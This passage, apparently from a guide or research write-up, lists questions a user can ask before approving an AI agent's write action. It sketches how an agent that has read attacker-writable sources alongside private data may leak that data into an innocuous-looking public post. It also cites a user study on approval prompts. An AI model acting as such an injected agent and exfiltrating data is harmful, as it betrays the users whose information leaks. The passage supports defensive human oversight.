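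3. **Where does it go?** Check who can read the destination as well as its name. An issue number looks the same on a public tracker as on a private one.
4. **What did the agent read before this?** The prompt won't show this, but the earlier tool calls in the conversation usually will. If they include both a source strangers can write to and data that must not leave, assume that the text may contain the private data, even if it looks like an ordinary reply.

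A user who can't answer one of these should refuse and tell the agent what to do differently. An unnecessary refusal usually means a retry, but a mistaken approval can't always be undone. For example, deleting a published plan doesn't help if someone has already copied it.

The evidence for these questions is indirect. They cover the information that helped people refuse unsafe requests in Hossain and colleagues' study, but nobody has tested whether people do as well when they have to find it themselves. At the pace measured in that study, checking ten writes a day would take roughly four minutes longer than with a conventional prompt, which is manageable if reads don't also need a prompt.
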